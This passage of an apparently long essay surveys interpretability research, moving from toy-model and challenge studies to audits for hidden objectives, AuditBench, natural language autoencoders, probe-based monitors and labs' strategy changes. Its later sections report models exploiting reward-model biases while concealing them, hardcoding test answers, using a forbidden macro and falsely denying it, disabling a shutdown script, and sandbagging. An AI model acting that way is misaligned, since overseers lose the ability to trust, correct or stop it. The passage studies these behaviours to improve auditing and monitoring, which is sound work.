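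They repeated the study with 79 larger models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" A model that follows the sentence's structure produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Fifty-nine models had a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences, and 76% of them mostly followed the structure. The reported rates imply that about 40% of the 20 models without such a head did so, and 67% of all 79. The head was therefore informative, but much less than the 76% alone makes it seem.

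### Forecasting without explaining

A head can indicate which rule a model follows without helping the model follow it. Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket models to attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any information about violations. Models whose heads consistently singled out violations then followed the nesting rule less. But models with "sign-matching" heads, which attend to violations or to the other positions depending on how the string ends, followed it more, so these heads had worked against the nesting rule even though their presence was a sign of it.

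This reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When they sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings, as a forecast requires, ablation tended to weaken nesting for both types. A quarter of the sign-matching heads had changed type between the two sets of strings. The question models are therefore a cleaner example of prediction without causation. Ablating the predictive heads in those models changed their preference for the structural rule by less than one percentage point on average.

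A correlation can support a forecast when two things share a cause. Li and colleagues give the example of red hair, which geneticists have linked to how people respond to painkillers. Hair colour can help predict the response, but dyeing someone's hair won't change it. Similarly, the training that teaches a model the nesting rule may also produce a head that tracks violations, whether or not the model uses that head to apply the rule. Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of this kind or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

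The forecast may be enough for someone who only wants to know how a model will treat strings like `())(`, and Li and colleagues defend it on those grounds. But it does not answer Woodward's questions about what would happen if the model were different. An engineer who removed a sign-matching head to stop a model from nesting might strengthen that behaviour instead. The forecast also rests on a correlation across many similar models, which a developer with one large model does not have. Researchers can predict a model's answer without a correct account of where the model stores it, just as research on editing facts showed they can control one.

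Causal evidence can still improve a forecast. Li and colleagues cite Jing Huang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that features affecting a model's answers on familiar inputs predicted its errors on unfamiliar ones better than other features did. They also cite a 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who used attention patterns to propose a specific way a model could fail, then built a "visual illusion" to test it. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022 when they repeated "Mary" to confuse GPT-2 small.

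However, the results of causal tests on familiar inputs may not hold on unfamiliar ones. Flattening attention in the bracket models lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar strings, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Ablating a component without harming performance on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing.

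### Casper's hidden rules

Li and colleagues chose the rules their models could learn. Casper had complained that researchers select tasks that suit their methods, and in February 2023 set two problems for others to solve. Each problem was a small trained network, and solvers had to recover the secret rule that had produced its training labels (Casper, *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, 2023). Because Casper had fixed the rule in advance, a persuasive but wrong account could be shown to be wrong.

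The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper gave several hints, including a picture of a "1" and the fact that the sorting rule was simple. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) describe how they found the rule. They plotted the activations of a 200-neuron layer in two dimensions and saw a V shape, with one class at the corner and the other along the two arms. Images generated to excite the neurons looked like a "1" or its negative. The picture from the hint lay at the far end of one arm, and its negative lay along the other.

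They concluded that the network puts a picture in one class if it is very similar to the hint or to its negative, and in the other class if it is neither. Casper had actually used distance from the hint picture, adding up the differences between pixels, and had put very small and very large distances in the same class. The two descriptions are almost equivalent. If every pixel $c_i$ of the hint is either 0 or 1, and the pixels $x_i$ of the other picture lie between 0 and 1, then

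$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The solvers measure similarity with the last sum, so a small distance means a high similarity. Handwritten digits also have some grey pixels, which make the match approximate.

The solvers' rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of pictures. They had found the measure by trial and error against the network's own labels, so this figure measures how well the rule fits those labels. They made firmer predictions about the network's neurons, labelling 48 as detectors of the "1", 31 as detectors of its negative and 121 as useless. If the labels were right, switching off one group of detectors should matter only for pictures similar to what that group detects. Doing so reduced performance on those pictures to chance and barely affected the others. They also replaced neurons' activations with those from other pictures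 that their account treated as equivalent, and 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability but regretted giving the picture as a hint. One person had used it to find the rule by playing with the network, without any mechanistic analysis. Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint, but because he gave it, the challenge was not a fair comparison of interpretability with simple experimentation.

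The second network, a one-layer transformer, labelled pairs of whole numbers. Its secret rule added and subtracted points under several conditions. One gave three points if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$, and another depended on the remainder when the whole part of $x^{1.5}$ was divided by 8. A pair was labelled 1 if its total was zero or more. In a second post, also called *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, the solvers explained how the network produced its labels but did not recover the rule. They argued that recovering it was intractable because the network had not learned it. According to Casper, the network seemed to label each pair based on nearby pairs from its training, and the solvers showed that nearly all the computation happened in its first step, which turns the numbers into activations.

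Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" rather than insisting on the secret rule. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain the network, because someone who knew the rule would still mispredict the network wherever it had failed to learn the rule. Those failures clustered near the rule's curved boundaries, and the solution did not explain why. Casper saw the result as a counterexample to the hope that networks contain tidy programs that researchers can find.

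### Estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC's AlgZoo challenge requires an estimate of a tiny network's accuracy from its weights that is at least as good as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. If the true accuracy is $p$, sampling $n$ inputs gives an average squared error of

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}$$

For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 samples typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. To stop a lucky guess from counting, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the resulting networks.

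The smallest solved case in its main family of networks has ten parameters. It receives two random numbers and must give the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is the smaller. The difference between its two scores has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with different positive values of $a_0$ and $a_1$ in six regions of the plane. In four regions, their relative size guarantees the right answer. In the other two, they differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048, so the line at which the network changes its answer is tilted very slightly away from the correct line, $x_0 = x_1$. The network errs only in the thin wedges between the two lines. Every direction in the plane is equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle:

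$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This closely matches the measured rate and took only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs.

ARC sets a stricter standard for full understanding, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts in an explanation are and any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. The total for the ten-parameter explanation is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in four regions and 22 for the two near-matches. ARC considers this plausibly equal to the amount of selection training needed to find those weights. The standard rules out explanations that only list what a network does case by case, because the number of regions, and so the bits needed for the list, grows exponentially in deeper networks.

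For the 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region. Its estimate was about as efficient as sampling. The 432-parameter network, which handles ten numbers, remained unsolved when ARC published the challenge. ARC had found neurons that track the largest number seen so far, and others that track the largest with one recent number left out. By extending this idea, its researchers hand-built a network that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their design, or turn their partial explanation into an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy. The bracket researchers, by contrast, could forecast without a causal explanation.

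ARC would regard matching sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough. Sampling is easy, but it works badly for rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An estimate from the weights might still detect the risk. ARC has also organised a contest to test estimation methods on wide networks with random weights, which have not learned anything.

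### Explaining after the fact

Segerie raised a broader objection in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argued that interpretability researchers mostly explain phenomena that others have already discovered, and that their work is a poor guide to future systems. Researchers first observed grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after fitting its training data, and then looked for the mechanism. Measurements of behaviour had already shown that models quickly learn to copy repeated text, and interpretability researchers then found that induction heads appear at the same time. Segerie asked whether there were any counterexamples.

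Segerie wanted warning of abilities that appear in new models. The bracket study and the repeated "Mary" example only partly address his point, because they involve predicting how existing models treat new inputs. To give the warning he wanted, researchers would have to state which ability will emerge, and roughly when, before anyone has trained the model.

In *Charbel Raphael and Lucius Discuss Interpretability* (2023), Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, conceded that most published interpretability was very bad and had basically no practical use. But he expected researchers to be able to recover the algorithms that networks run, instead of telling stories about which neurons correlate with dogs. He argued that a network with more parameters than training examples could not generalise unless it had found a comparatively simple solution. Researchers who understood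 that solution could write it as an ordinary program, which would be a demanding test of their understanding.

The argument gives a reason to think a short description exists, but much less reason to think people can find it. The 432-parameter network generalises well to new numbers, yet ARC's researchers could not fully explain it.

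## Audits, monitors and the change of aims at two laboratories

People who check a new model before its release can't wait for a full explanation of its weights. They need to know whether training has given the model an unwanted aim, and after release they need to notice when it misbehaves. Researchers can measure success at both tasks, so they can use them to test whether interpretability helps even when its explanations are incomplete.

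### A hidden objective

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice audit with a known answer. The researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal its reason for doing so.

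Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and tests of behaviour. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. Because the successful teams had the data as well as the weights, their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

A follow-up by Trenton Bricken and colleagues in July 2025 suggests that the autoencoder's training data mattered most. They replaced the human teams with AI agents, which could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when the autoencoder's training text left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, worry that the autoencoder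 may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. A company auditing its own model could search the training documents directly.

### AuditBench

One model with one objective is a small sample. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled the behaviours using either conversations that displayed them or documents that described them. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them examples of unrevealing answers or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

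An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and most of the extra tools did not help:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
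| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only change how the agent prompts the model. The first, text completion, has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. The second has it write what a user might say next, which can reveal the kind of conversation it was trained on. The third, prefilling, lets the agent choose the first words of the model's answer. The improvement came from the helper model, which tried many varied prompts at once.

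"White-box" tools, which read or change activations, did worse than these. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. After the stronger training, agents with white-box tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than agents that could only chat.

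One of the behaviours, scepticism about laws to regulate AI, shows that a tool's apparent usefulness depends on what it is compared with. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts on one model. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because latents for AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with either prefilling or text completion when a helper wrote the prompts.

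The scores also depend on the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces relevant evidence but the agent fails to use it. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, the autoencoder highlighted latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

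The targets may also be too easy for interpretability methods. Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces in a model's activations. An aim that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave fainter traces.

### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary English. Nobody can check such a description directly, because nobody knows in advance what the activations encode. *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an indirect check, in which a second model has to rebuild the activations from the description alone.

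The researchers start with two copies of the model they want to study and repeat four steps:

1. They run the original model on a text and record its activations, $h$, at one token in one layer.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activations, $\hat{h}$.
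4. The researchers measure the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small distance.

They report the share of the variation in the activations that survives the trip through text:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

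Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

As with sparse autoencoders, a description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which is told to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. It also means a description can sound like a report of a model's thoughts partly because the verbalizer began by imitating such reports.

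Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for a private code between the two copies. If the verbalizer's wording carried hidden information, rewording the descriptions should ruin the reconstructions. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie mostly in the descriptions' meaning.

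### Independent checks

The most convincing check came from a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They later found matching training data, which is evidence from outside the model.

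In another test, a calculation tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's output would change. For the couplet about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with the related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the results to Opus 4.6's activations at the line break, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In a second experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number although its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, even though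 the edit didn't specify an answer. The researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface, however, and they describe it as brittle.

The descriptions also make many false claims about the text the model has just read. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify single claims. False claims related to the topic still helped somewhat, which may be why training didn't remove them. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still points the reconstructor towards Korean history.

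These error rates cover only claims that a person can check against the text, which excludes claims about a model's intentions. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a script after being told not to, and added a line saying it had used none. The macro and the false line are visible in the script. Only the verbalizer's descriptions suggest that the model meant the line to mislead whoever graded the work, and a fluent verbalizer could have inferred that motive from the situation rather than read it from the activations.

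Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they used the descriptions to detect whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. They couldn't observe the model's belief, so they changed conditions that ought to affect it. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and generally less often after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs of this awareness, and in 7 of those 10 the model never expressed it in words.

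The percentages are useful for comparing conditions but do not measure how often the model believes it is being tested. A transcript counted as aware if any one of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned testing. If each description independently had a 0.1% chance of falsely mentioning testing, about 5% of transcripts ($1 - 0.999^{50}$) would count as aware by chance. The method can also miss real cases. In a test of whether the model would use blackmail, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 samples did not cover the relevant sentences.

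### The hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the fictional Oxford study. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that excluded the invented documents, and gave both autoencoders to an auditing agent. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

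Agents with the natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help the agents. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea.

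The descriptions still raised the agents' success rate when the agents could search all the training data, but added nothing when they could search only the part that contained the invented documents, where a plain search worked well. The descriptions also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

Some choices favoured the new method. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained traces of the Oxford documents, although this would also be true in a real audit. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, and descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. They also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, then checked the grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand. AuditBench came out three months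 before the method, so it doesn't compare the descriptions with the prompting tools that did best there.

### Probes as monitors

Natural language autoencoders are too slow to read everything a model does. Describing the activations at a single token takes about 500 tokens of new text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000. A linear probe needs only a weighted sum of the activations:

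$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and the monitor raises an alarm when $s$ passes a threshold. For a layer with 5,000 activations, computing $s$ takes about 5,000 multiplications per token, a tiny fraction of the number the model performs.

Probes need little computation, which matters because misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that a probe catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 1,095 exchanges, fewer than one in ten of which are harmful. That would be a poor basis for accusing anyone, but a slower and more careful reviewer can now examine those exchanges instead of all million. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a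 model that reviews exchanges, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works. The team's test on harmful requests helps explain why, since a linear probe outperformed sparse autoencoders.

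But a probe can be reliable without explaining anything about how the model works. Suppose a model recognises a harmful request by combining the user's stated purpose with the danger of the information, and the result raises several activations in a later layer. A probe on that layer can detect the result, but it would do so equally well if the model had matched the request to similar ones from its training. We therefore can't infer from the probe's accuracy which process the model used. The probe might also detect a side effect that the model never uses, as can happen with probes that predict a coming rhyme.

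Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and probes that detect the signal. This evidence supports using the probes. The title's claim about what models know needs more evidence, because a signal could accompany cheating without representing the fact that it is cheating. That difference matters for an explanation, but it may not matter for a monitor as long as the signal keeps accompanying the behaviour.

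### Google DeepMind's change of aim

In August 2025 Potts wrote that interpretability had no safety successes yet. By December, DeepMind's team could point to one from Anthropic, and Nanda opened a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had never misbehaved in Anthropic's tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. They did not need a circuit for the behaviour, and sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering.

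On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are objectively scored tasks that researchers can attempt on current models. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

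In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and traced the behavior to confusion over two conflicting instructions. After they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. They ended the investigation without using any tool that reads activations.

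Nanda and colleagues criticise their past work in much the same terms as many outside critics. They write that researchers can easily fool themselves, and that interpretability researchers, themselves included, are biased towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques. They now think their 2024 work on sparse autoencoders would have gone much faster if they had measured it by practical tests instead of reconstruction. They also no longer consider small models such as GPT-2 small useful settings by default, because findings there may be quirks that don't carry over to the most capable models.

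### Anthropic's change of aim

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team has moved over the past year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues some basic research at different levels of abstraction.

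One reason is that people may become less able to monitor models by reading what they write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Another reason is that demand for investigations is growing. After incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic needed to find out why the model had acted as it did.

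Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is consistent with the false details that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found.

### Retreat or adaptation

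Many readers took DeepMind's announcement as an admission that the earlier programme had delivered too little. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. One commenter on the DeepMind post, a long-standing sceptic, thanked Nanda for changing course openly but said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. The commenter blamed a culture of "genius worship" for the approach's long dominance.

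The laboratories' statements support much of this reading. Nanda and colleagues say that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, and Lindsey describes a similar experience at Anthropic. Neither announcement suggests that the teams had nearly achieved their original aim when they turned to other work.

But the teams also faced problems that hardly existed when they set that aim. In 2022, models did not reliably recognise safety tests, and nobody had to investigate an AI agent's attack on a real system. Simple tools turned out to work on some of the new problems. A team that ignored this and continued decomposing networks would have put its method before its purpose. Nanda and colleagues want part of the field to continue reverse-engineering, but they claim that the next researcher to choose a project would usually do more good with a practical one.

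Others have continued the work. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on the subject. Two months before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata argued that the outlook for mechanistic understanding may be far better than researchers had feared, because they can study neurons directly.

### Does scoring tasks end basic science?

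*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay written in reply to DeepMind's post, objects that the new standard requires researchers to beat prompting at tasks that suit prompting, even though looking inside a model takes more effort. It argues that projects then survive if they raise a score, whether or not anyone understands more. The essay cites natural language autoencoders as a failure on both counts, since nobody can trace which part of the activations produced a description, and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal.

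A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so a rule favouring work with a foreseeable benefit within ten years would have steered them away from that work. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest, practical steps.

Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and say that their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. But they think the field already does too much of it, because researchers enjoy it. They suggest deciding after about two weeks whether to continue, and eventually testing any insight on a task. Lindsey, whom they consulted, finds such tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way.

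A task can also test understanding. Researchers searching for a hidden objective are trying to explain why a model behaves as it does, and a researcher who claims to know a mechanism can test that claim by predicting the mechanism's effect on new inputs. Such a standard would rule out the Donkey Kong transistor without ruling out basic science. Tasks scored only on detection or control are riskier, because a probe or a steering direction can get the best score without anyone explaining the mechanism.

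AuditBench supports the essay's complaint that interpretability methods often perform worse than simpler ones. The essay's criticism of natural language autoencoders is only partly right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that the verbalizer is a black box, but agents that used it found the hidden objective in conditions where a sparse autoencoder did not help.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the simpler methods will keep working. Lindsey argues that reading a model's output will reveal less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would justify using tools that read activations. Another auditing game in 2025 provides some evidence for this, since black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. But in AuditBench, the white-box tools helped least on the models trained most strongly against confessing, where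 auditors would most need an alternative to asking the model.
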